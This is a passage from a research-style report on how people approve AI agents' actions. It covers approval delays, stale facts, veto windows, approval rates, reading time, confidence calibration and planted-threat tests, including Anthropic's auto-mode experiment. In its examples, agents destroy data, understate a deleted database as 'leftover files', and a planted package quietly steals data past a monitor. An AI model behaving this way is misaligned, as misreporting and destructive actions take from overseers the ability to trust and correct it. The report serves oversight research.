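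Checking the claims in an agent's report doesn't reveal facts that the report leaves out. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave more out. For consent, a tool also needs to link each consequential action in the log to the sentence that discloses it. In the ten-action example, such a tool would show that the report discloses the deleted database only as "leftover files".

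## How do delay and time pressure change what an approver knows?

An approval prompt can be accurate when the agent produces it and wrong by the time a person reads it. In the earlier example, a user came back from lunch, approved the deletion of three temporary files and lost a folder of results that another program had just written. While working on something else, approvers also forget what an agent was doing, and they miss things when events move faster than they can follow.

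### Four intervals

Suppose the lunch example happened at these times:

| Time | Event | Interval that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The agent does a dry run, which lists three temporary files | |
| 12:01 | The agent proposes the deletion | |
| 12:30 | Another program writes the results into the folder | |
| 12:55 | The user first sees the prompt | Notice delay: 54 minutes |
| 12:56 | The user answers Yes | Review time: 1 minute |
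| 12:58 | The command runs | Execution delay: 2 minutes |
| 9:00 the next day | The user finds that the results are gone | Discovery delay: about 20 hours |

During the notice delay, the approver learns nothing from the prompt, the information in it gets older, and the approver's memory of the task fades. Before the action, the approver can learn more from the prompt only during the review time, though a long review doesn't prove that they did. During the execution delay, the information keeps getting older after the approver has stopped checking it.

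The discovery delay affects later decisions, though not the original one. Until the user discovers the loss, they may approve further steps that build on it. They may also lose the chance to repair it. For example, if a backup program keeps only the latest copy, a user can restore a deleted database only until the nightly backup replaces that copy.

The harness can automatically log when the agent made the proposal, when the person answered and when the command started. The first look is harder to log, because software can detect when a prompt was in the active window but not whether anyone was looking at it. The harness should also record when the agent gathered each fact. In the example, the list of files was 58 minutes old when the command ran, and none of the four intervals shows that by itself.

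Harm usually has to be discovered through a user's report or a later check. Harm that nobody has found yet has no discovery time, so an investigator should report it as undiscovered after a given number of days. Leaving it out of the average would make discovery look faster than it is.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording human approval latency. For handovers of control from an agent to a person, it separates the time to acknowledge the handover from the time to "competent control", and also counts what the agent does during the delay. The same distinction is useful for approvals, since a person can open a prompt long before they remember enough to judge it.

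### When the facts change after the review

Information goes stale even when no person is involved. A desktop agent takes a screenshot, works out what to do and then clicks. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between screenshot and click on ten tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds. If a person took five minutes to approve the click, the screenshot would be about fifty times as old when the agent clicked.

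*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a web page changes between an agent's decision and its click. In one task, an agent should buy a ticket only if it costs $600 or less. The agent sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks.

With an approver added, a prompt asks the user whether to click "Buy" for this ticket and shows the $500 price. The user agrees, but the price rises before the agent clicks, so the user spends $700. The agent has made exactly the click that the user approved, and a signature that covered only the click and the ticket would still match because those arguments haven't changed.

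To prevent this, the software can save the conditions the approval depends on, such as the same ticket, a price of no more than $600 and at least one ticket left. Just before the click, it reads the page again. If a condition no longer holds, it stops and asks the user again with the new price. For the deletion, it would repeat the dry run and compare the result with the list the user saw. The new folder would show up as a difference, so the command wouldn't run.

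The conditions for stopping the agent need to be chosen carefully. Stopping after any change to the page would interrupt the user whenever an advertisement refreshed, but checking only the price would miss a new notice that tickets are non-refundable. If a user approves sharing a file with "the finance group" and someone then adds an outside contractor to the group, the approved command gives the contractor access. To catch this, the software would have to check the group's list of members as well as its name.

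Jiang and colleagues tried ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. Every agent failed both when information such as a price changed and when something such as a one-time password expired. Three agents coped with layout changes because they selected a button by its identity on the page instead of its position on the screen. This method didn't help when the button stayed the same but the price changed.

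The researchers then added a recheck to one agent. Their software recorded changes to the page while the agent planned. If it found any just before the action, it cancelled the action and alerted the user. With the recheck, none of the 14 cases failed in ten runs each, whereas telling the agent to watch for page changes made no measurable difference. The recheck left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action, compared with a planning time of around 10 seconds, and added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. Xu's recheck, which compares the screen before and after, missed changes that left the page looking the same. It also took less than 0.1 seconds, so speed is not a good reason to skip rechecking.

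Neither experiment included a human approver, so neither shows how often facts change during a person's review. That depends on the task. A concert ticket's price may change in minutes, while a file in a folder that nobody else uses may stay the same for months.

The agent can also cause the change itself. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that saves a proposed call with all its parameters and resumes from the same point after approval. The agent can work on other tasks while it waits. This avoids wasted time, and the saved call stays identical to the one the person approved. But if the agent edits the same project in the meantime, the call may have a different effect when it runs.

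### Interruptions and several agents at once

People have a sensible reason to look away from an agent: watching it is mostly waiting. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents at once, most often three. The developers started extra agents to fill the time they would otherwise have spent waiting for the first.

The developers often discovered late that an agent had stopped to ask a question. Errors and requests for clarification needed the quickest response, but the developers missed these most consistently. Returning to the work was also difficult. One developer who had switched to another window couldn't remember or find what they had told the agent in the first. Seven of the 14 kept written notes of decisions and results, partly to help them resume work.

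Approval requests also queue when one person oversees several agents. If three agents send requests at the same time and each takes two minutes to review, the third waits four minutes. The approver also has to recall a different task for each request.

The software can also confuse approvers. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists faults to test for, based on Joshi's experience building one harness and trying ten others. One is a status display that reads "Nothing running" while an agent waits for approval. Another is a harness that keeps only one "current request", so it can apply a person's answer to a request they never saw. Giving each request its own identifier prevents this.

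Long and colleagues built a tool, ParallelPilot, to shorten the notice delay. It plans which tasks can run together, keeps summaries of each session and shows all the agents on one dashboard. When an agent needs an answer, its card turns yellow, blinks and displays the question. Sixteen developers worked on two sets of six small programming tasks, one with the tool and one with their usual kind of setup, for up to 20 minutes each.

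| Result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Clear picture of overall progress (1–7) | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The first four differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the last two were not. Developers reported noticing much more often that an agent needed them, but they did not feel much better able to correct it. A blinking card shows which agent has a question, but the developer still needs to know enough about that agent's work to answer.

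Some participants thought the dashboard had made them less familiar with the agents' work. Two said that checking each session by hand normally refreshed their memory of what the agent was doing. Another described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation". These few comments don't establish that dashboards make people less informed, especially since the control ratings rose slightly. Participants also didn't have to review the code, so completing more tasks is weak evidence of how well they understood the work. It would be better to test people on an agent's work when they return to it, with and without the dashboard.

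### Watching an agent in real time

Watching continuously removes most of the notice delay, but it creates time pressure. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this with websites that manipulate their users through tactics such as ticking a consent box in advance or hiding terms in small print. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised eight more by watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. They could pause the recording. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

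The screen showed the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other. Eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Participants also looked mainly at whatever the agent was using. One participant, whose agent had selected a product, said, "I did not even see other ones."

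Yet supervised tasks usually ended better. The paper says supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results show that avoidance of the manipulation rose in ten, stayed at 100 percent in four and fell in two. Avoidance rose most for pre-ticked settings, from 33 to 80 percent. Each percentage is based on only about ten people, so the results for single tasks are rough.

People avoided more manipulation when supervising an agent than when working alone, but they noticed slightly less of it. They reported noticing none in 66 percent of supervised tasks and 59 percent of solo tasks. Tang and colleagues explain that people often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, even if they hadn't identified the trick. The agent was also fairly careful, because the researchers had chosen the one that did best in earlier tests. A good outcome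 is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor knew what was happening.

### How often should an agent stop for a check?

Frequent checks catch mistakes early but take time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a model for choosing the checkpoints that minimize expected total time. They based it on how eight people dealt with agents' mistakes. The participants looked at the result, searched the steps from the beginning if something was wrong, told the agent what to fix and waited while it redid the work from that point.

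The model needs the number of steps, the probability that the agent gets each step right, and four times:

- *confirm*: the time to check whether the work so far is right
- *diagnose*: the time to inspect one step when looking for the error
- *correct*: the time to tell the agent what to fix
- *redo*: the agent's time to repeat one step

Suppose the last confirmed step is i and the next checkpoint is after step j. The expected time to finish is

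T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose × (m − i) + correct + redo × (j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m between i + 1 and j. V(j) is the expected time from step j onwards if the remaining checkpoints are in the best places. If the next checkpoint is further away, the user confirms less often, but after an error the user has more steps to search and the agent has more to redo. The program works backwards from the last step and, for each starting point, picks the next checkpoint that gives the lowest expected time.

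A two-step task shows the trade-off. An agent copies amounts from scanned invoices and then builds a summary from them. Each step has an 80 percent chance of being right. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5, and redoing one takes 120. In this simplified example, redone work is always right and explaining the fix takes no time.

If the user checks after each step, the two confirmations take 20 seconds. Each step has a 20 percent chance of adding 5 + 120 = 125 seconds, so the expected total is 20 + 2 × 0.2 × 125 = 70 seconds.

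If the user checks only at the end, they confirm once. There is a 20 percent chance that the amounts are wrong, which adds 5 + 240 = 245 seconds because the agent must redo both steps. There is a 16 percent chance that only the summary is wrong, which adds 10 + 120 = 130 seconds. The expected total is 10 + 0.2 × 245 + 0.16 × 130 = 79.8 seconds, so the extra check is worthwhile.

| Chance that each step is right | Time to redo a step | Check after each step | Check at the end |
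|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 seconds | **70.0 seconds** | 79.8 seconds |
| 80% | 20 seconds | 30.0 seconds | **23.8 seconds** |
| 95% | 120 seconds | 32.5 seconds | **28.4 seconds** |

The extra check stops being worthwhile if the work is quick to redo or the agent is more reliable. In a simulated 16-step task, the full model put a checkpoint at nearly every step when the agent got at most 70 percent of steps right, and only at the end when the agent got 99 percent right.

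Zhou and colleagues compared their checkpoints with a single check at the end in a study of 48 people. The participants supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. The extra checkpoints cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5 percent, and 39 participants preferred them. Each confirmation was also 38 percent faster because there were fewer steps to consider.

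The checkpoints reduced the time taken by about 29 percent when the agent's error came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the error came late. The agent made a mistake in six of each person's seven trials. At the accuracy per step that the researchers assumed, only about two thirds of such tasks would contain a mistake, so the study somewhat favored checking.

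The model minimizes time rather than the approver's ignorance. It assumes that a person who checks the work always recognizes an error, but in the researchers' preliminary study people missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. It also assumes that the agent can redo whatever went wrong. A person checking after `git clean -fdx` would find the database gone, but the agent can't redo the user's week of typing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions account for losses other than time and require checks for high-stakes actions. A person has to check an irreversible action before the agent takes it, however reliable the agent is.

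### If nobody answers

When an agent asks for approval and gets no reply, its software, or harness, can wait, refuse the action or go ahead. Joshi reports what five harnesses do in this case, and four of them wait indefinitely. Waiting avoids deciding on the person's behalf, but it can stall the work and let the facts in the prompt become out of date. Joshi suggests sending a single reminder as one option. When a scheduled run starts with nobody present, Joshi recommends that the harness immediately refuse any action that needs approval.

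*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents' actions, recommends refusing an action when its approval request times out. If the software has postponed an action to gather more information, the specification also forbids it from going ahead just because time has run out.

Refusing a request that times out is usually the safer default, but not always. In a thread on the Cursor forum, *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a user complains about requests to switch the agent into planning mode. A reply explains that these requests expire after 15 seconds. If the user is in another window at the time, Cursor tells the agent that the user rejected the switch, although nobody clicked Reject. The user may have wanted a plan to review and loses that chance. The agent is also misinformed about what the user wants. Telling it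 that nobody answered would be more accurate.

Google's coding agent Jules has the opposite default. It shows the user a plan before it writes code, but if the user navigates away, it eventually approves the plan itself, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. This is management by exception, and the time before the automatic approval is a veto window. In January 2026, Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* announced a second agent that reviews plans that no person has to approve, and reported 9.5 percent fewer task failures. The review may well improve the plans, but it doesn't inform the user who left.

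A veto window is weaker evidence of consent than an explicit yes, because silence has more possible explanations. Suppose 100 plans each have a ten-minute window, and the user reads and agrees with 60, is away for 30, and is still reading the other 10 when time runs out. A log that records only the outcome would show 100 approvals. If the software had required a yes, it would have recorded 60 approvals and 40 unanswered requests.

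People supervising Operator tended to accept its actions while the recording played, but almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the agent asked mainly about important actions such as placing an order. Still, letting the recording play took no effort and counted as approval, even from someone who had missed the action.

A person can also say yes carelessly, but an explicit yes at least shows that someone responded to the request. A log should therefore distinguish a person's yes from an approval by timer, and a person's no from a request that expired. For a veto window, it should also record whether the plan appeared on the user's screen, and for how long.

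## Can approval rates, reading time or confidence show that an approver understood?

Even a log that distinguishes approvals by a person from automatic approvals by a timer doesn't record what the person knew. Companies can easily collect other figures, such as how often people approve, how long they take and how sure they feel, and any of these would be a convenient measure of understanding if it were accurate.

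The approval rate is the easiest of the three to collect. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. An August article from Anthropic put the figure at 97 percent. Neither article explains the rise. Agents may have proposed fewer bad actions, users may have become less careful, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

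Many users also choose to see fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. About half of command-line users had standing rules for shell commands in June, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. An approval rate leaves out every action that runs without a prompt because of these settings.

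### Two approvers with the same approval rate

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and 20 of them are harmful. A careful approver refuses 18 of the harmful ones, plus 12 harmless ones that seem unnecessary. A careless approver refuses 30 requests at random.

| | Careful approver | Careless approver |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, out of 20 | 18 | 0.6 on average |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 980 | 12 | 29.4 on average |
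| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Unsafe approval rate | 10% | 97% |

In general,

approval rate = h × u + (1 − h) × (1 − f)

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, u is the unsafe approval rate and f is the false refusal rate. A usage log supplies only the left-hand side. It sets a limit on u only if harmful requests outnumber refusals. If 50 of the 1,000 requests had been harmful, 30 refusals could have stopped at most 30 of them, so at least 40 percent would have gone through.

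Nobody has published h for Claude Code, but it is probably small. When Anthropic ran its automated classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, it blocked 0.4 percent, and Anthropic counted those blocks as mistakes. If harmful requests are that rare, even an ideal approver would approve almost every request. Anthropic infers from the 97 percent approval rate that many users approve by reflex. That may well be true, but its experiment with a planted dangerous command, discussed in the next section, is much better evidence.

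Users reject 39 percent of plans, which suggests that they read at least part of them, but a rejection doesn't show that the user noticed the plan's risks. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 65 percent named a misunderstood task and 54 percent a wrong or overcomplicated approach, but only 34 percent named a risky or destructive command. A user who rejects a plan because it uses the wrong library may not have noticed that it also deletes a database.

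An edit reveals more about what an approver knew than a refusal does, because an approver might refuse for any reason. In the invoice example, an approver who answers "send it, but take out the raw rows" must have known about the raw rows. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists the edit rate, along with approval time and rejection rate, as evidence that human approval is more than a formality.

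Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people disagree with an agent less often over time, which could mean that they are becoming more acquiescent. A decline alone can't confirm this, because the agent may also be improving. The suspicion is reasonable, though, since a third of the practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* admitted that they had become less careful about permission requests.

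### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of oversight in *Looks Fine to Me*. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people thought they had evaluated the agent's work. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly did to check it, such as reading the code, running it on new inputs or questioning the agent. *Effective oversight* means they found and fixed the fault in the work.

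Thirty-six people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, each did two rounds of three short tasks with a coding agent. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one that passed the automatic checks despite a silent defect, and one that failed them because of a visible fault. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the result and how thoroughly they had checked it.

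In one task, the agent wrote a program to total a member's charges. Its silent defect was that it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The table shows how far their checking went.

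| Stage | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without such a targeted test. The biggest drop came between the first two stages, where people reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five tasks, the evidence was on the screen but the person didn't understand what it meant.

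Mitchell and colleagues propose monitoring whether approvers ask for more information as the stakes rise. These results suggest that just counting such requests would be misleading, since people checked something in 92 percent of the tasks and still missed most of the defects. Someone would also have to judge whether each check could have revealed the defect.

Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents, which made no detectable difference. Self-described beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

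The participants were accepting finished code in a low-stakes study, so these rates don't apply to permission prompts, although the relationships between the measures are more likely to apply.

### What reading time can show

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, so time spent is some evidence of whether they noticed it. But the measured time includes correcting the code and testing it again, so part of the extra time was probably spent after they found the defect. To find out how much, a researcher would need to record when each person first recognized the problem.

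Comparing tasks gives another reason for caution.

| Task | Resolved | Average minutes | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 9 of 12 | 6.1 | 4.50 |
| Tags | 6 of 12 | 10.1 | 3.83 |
| Waitlist | 5 of 11 | 6.4 | 4.27 |
| Equipment | 4 of 12 | 7.9 | 4.00 |
| Attendance | 3 of 12 | 7.3 | 4.08 |
| Conflicts | 1 of 12 | 8.7 | 4.08 |

People spent two and a half minutes longer on Conflicts than on Billing, but only one of them resolved the defect in Conflicts. The program was supposed to merge overlapping classes, but it also merged back-to-back classes because it used `<=` instead of `<`. A person can look at that symbol for a long time without noticing the mistake. A company that treated seven minutes as proof of careful review would have accepted the average time on Conflicts but not on Billing.

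A very short time can rule out reading, since nobody reads a forty-line script in one second. The approver may still understand the script because they already know it, and an expert needs only a moment to recognize `git clean -fdx`. A long time is harder to interpret, since the approver may have been on the phone while the prompt was open.

Comparing people with themselves makes more sense. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether a person's review time rises as the agent's actions become more complicated. If someone spends four seconds each on a one-word command and a long script, they probably aren't reading the script.

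Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for physical signs of attention. Participants typed nothing for 62 percent of the time on tasks where they resolved the defect, against 43 percent where they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Smart glasses recorded their fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Across all participants, successful tasks had fewer fixations per minute, but the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other had more fixations per minute on the one they resolved. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't distinguish success from failure.

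### Confidence and calibration

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79 percent) where they missed the silent defect. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded than when they failed (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round). After seeing how their first-round solutions had done, they resolved 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, up from 10 of 36, but their average confidence hardly changed.

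Ratings of thoroughness distinguished resolved defects from missed ones somewhat better, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones. The 16 people who resolved one defect and missed another rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings didn't check more than others, so a single rating is weak evidence of how much someone checked.

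*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports similar overconfidence. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. Eighty-six programmers judged whether assertions written by a model were correct. They correctly judged 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. They were more confident with a poor explanation than with none (4.25 against 3.99), although their judgements were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones.

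Asking people whether they understand agents in general is no more reliable. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 73.0 percent of 115 practitioners believed they fully understood the agent's behaviour and 62.6 percent doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, so at least a third must have said both.

A rating of 4 out of 5 is also hard to check, because it doesn't state how often the person expects to be right. A probability does. People are *calibrated* if the events they call 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time. The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of such forecasts:

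Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the person gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

Suppose three approvers see five commands and estimate the chance that each will delete something the user wants to keep. Only the fifth does.

| Approver | Estimate for each of commands 1–4 | Estimate for command 5 | Brier score |
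|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) ÷ 5 = 0.16 |
| B | 10% | 70% | (4 × 0.01 + 0.09) ÷ 5 = 0.026 |
| C | 0% | 0% | (4 × 0 + 1) ÷ 5 = 0.20 |

Approver A is perfectly calibrated, since one command in five was harmful, but doesn't know which one. B's score is lower because B can tell harmful commands from safe ones, which is what an approver needs to do.

Rare harm distorts the Brier score, as it does the approval rate. If only one command in 100 were harmful, C would get a near-perfect score of 0.01 by always estimating zero risk. An investigator should compare each approver with someone who always estimates the average risk, and report the estimates for harmful actions separately.

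### Phone permissions and browser warnings

Researchers faced the same problem with earlier kinds of prompt. In 2012, Android phones listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In each group, 17 percent paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and 42 percent of the laboratory group didn't know that the permissions existed. Only 3 percent of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. In the laboratory group, 24 percent showed a competent but imperfect understanding.

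Users looked more attentive in 2013 field data covering more than 25 million browser warnings. They clicked past only 7 to 23 percent of warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites, but 33 percent of warnings about insecure connections in Firefox and 70 percent in Chrome. The rate depends heavily on the type of warning and the browser.

Two years later, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues described a new version of Chrome's connection warning in *Improving SSL Warnings*. It had plainer text and a bright blue button for the safe choice, and users had to click "Advanced" to see the link to proceed. In a field experiment, the share of safe choices rose from 30.9 to 58.3 percent. With the new text in the old layout, the share was only 32.1 percent, so nearly all the improvement came from the layout. After the release, safe choices among ordinary users rose from 37 to 62 percent and stayed near that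 level for months.

Understanding barely improved. The researchers asked people what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49.2 percent correctly chose "A hacker might read your email" over "Your computer might get malware", up from 37.7 percent with the old text but about what random guessing between the two answers would produce.

The blue button protected people who didn't understand the threat. Protecting such people was the researchers' fallback goal in case they couldn't achieve comprehension. A drop in approvals after a company redesigns its prompt therefore isn't evidence that approvers know more.

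### Asking approvers to predict the effects

A more direct method is to ask approvers what the action will change, who will receive anything and whether they can undo it, then compare their answers with what happens. They should answer before seeing the outcome, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how well they would have predicted it.

| Action | Question | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer |
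|---|---|---|---|
| `git clean -fdx` | What will disappear? | All untracked files, including the test database | Only temporary files |
| `git clean -fdx` | Can you get it back? | Only from a backup | Yes, with the agent's rewind function |
| Email report.csv | What will the auditor receive? | Raw invoice rows | Summary totals |

SAGAT hides the screen to test what people already have in mind. The prompt can stay visible during these questions, because they test whether the approver can work out the action's effects from everything available, including their knowledge of the project.

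The Android survey is a good model for writing the wrong answers. Each question included one option that was completely wrong and another that tested a finer distinction, such as whether permission to read a calendar also allows changes to it. People could also answer "I don't know". For agents, offering that option would separate approvers who are mistaken from those who know they are guessing and approve anyway.

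With a fixed list of answers, some people will guess correctly. If those who don't know the answer pick evenly among the options, then

share who know = (share correct − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

On a question with four options, guessing alone would get 25 percent correct, so a result of 62 percent correct would mean that about 49 percent knew the answer. The email question about browser warnings had two options, so its result of 49.2 percent correct gives an estimate of zero percent who knew the answer.

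Like the tests of Caper, this test should include harmless actions, because some people assume the worst. When Felt and colleagues asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored a warning on a bank's website, only 18 percent chose bank statements, the intended answer. Sixty-five percent chose "All of the above", which included documents on their own computer.

The investigator also has to make sure the answer key is correct. After the Android survey, Felt and colleagues discovered that any app could view or edit the photo library without permission, so they had to change the correct answer to their question about the camera. For questions about an agent's action, a trial run can supply many of the correct answers.

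### How asking changes the answer

As with SAGAT, questions asked before the decision show people what to check. Mitchell and colleagues recommend questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" for this purpose, to keep approvers thinking at important moments. They also suggest having people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. These may be good product features, but a researcher who asks such questions before the decision learns how people behave with prompts that most approvers don't get.

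One solution is to ask the question immediately after the person clicks Yes, while the software holds the action, so that the question can't influence the approval. The person should then be able to withdraw the approval, because it would be wrong to run a command they now object to. The withdrawals are also useful evidence. If many people change their minds once they have to name what a command will delete, their first answers didn't take the deletion into account.

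Questioning approvers about one request may change how they handle later ones. After seeing the first-round results in *Looks Fine to Me*, one participant suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully. But the effect of a single surprise may fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. To measure the effect of asking, a researcher could question a random half of the approvers about one request and compare how both halves handle later requests.

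How people expect the researcher or employer to use the results also matters. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring approvers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less useful once people start aiming for a good score. An approver can increase their recorded reading time by leaving the prompt open while doing something else. Correct predictions are harder to fake, although an approver could ask the agent for the answers.

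## How often do approvers stop a harmful action planted as a test?

In a seeded test, software plants a harmful-looking request among the ordinary ones, records whether the approver refuses it, and never carries it out. The approver learns about the test only afterwards, if at all. This avoids a problem with asking approvers about a request, which alerts them that it deserves a closer look.

### Planted threats at airports

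Airport security has used the method for decades, under the name threat image projection. Software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff search the bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes early American systems that recorded every screener's answers and saved them every three months so that aviation officials could judge the security teams.

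The European Commission's *EC Regulation 2015/1998* (2015), as first adopted, forbids any sign to the screener that a fake image is coming and requires the threats to appear in varying positions. Systems that show a complete fake bag, instead of adding a threat to a real one, should not show a screener the same bag twice within 12 months. A seeded test for people who approve coding agents' actions would need similar variety, since they would soon recognize a test that always used the same command.

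*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. But they caught only 79 percent of the real items, a lower share than for the planted images, some of which look artificial. Planted-image scores are therefore better for comparing screeners than for predicting how many real threats they will catch.

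It also takes many tests to score one person. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 planted images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. They found that reliability followed the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of k tests = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Since 100 tests have a reliability of 0.7, the reliability of a single test, r, is 0.02, so we can learn almost nothing about a person from one planted image. The airport planted threats in 2.9 percent of bags. At that rate, someone who answers 50 approval prompts a day would need about 14 working weeks to see 100 planted requests.

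### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a seeded test of approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

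The testers refused the planted harmful command 143 times (13.6 percent). Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, which blocked 937 (89 percent). Readers can work out from the published totals how the two sets of answers overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

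If either a tester or auto mode could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent. Adding a tester to auto mode would therefore have stopped almost no additional commands.

With this many testers, chance alone could move the 13.6 percent by only about two points in either direction. The bigger uncertainty is how far the result applies to ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose if a command destroyed it. The result therefore mixes decision gaps with comprehension gaps, and questioning each tester afterwards could have separated the two. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, so the true figure for developers at work could be higher or lower.

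Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the result could mean either that about one tester in seven is reliably careful or that every tester is careful about one time in seven. In the first case, an employer could send risky requests to the careful people, but that wouldn't help in the second.

The commands were visibly dangerous, so the experiment didn't test hidden harm. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, raised this problem in a blog post about Anthropic's results. He described a hypothetical third-party package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests, using a tool that secretly steals data. Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop this. The tests of Caper support his doubt, since the version tested there let through most of the harm concealed in project code.

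Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in its announcement that auto mode would become the default. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. Willison accepted that people get tired of confirming actions and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he noted that it still missed 11 percent of the commands. He wanted independent confirmation mainly of a separate claim about auto mode's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

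An earlier test was more favorable to human reviewers. In March, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that its agents had attempted during employees' real work. Some of these were collected because an employee had refused them, so people had caught at least a few. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". That warning is compatible with the August experiment, which shows that auto mode stops obvious dangers more often than a typical paid tester does.

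### Telling discernment from caution

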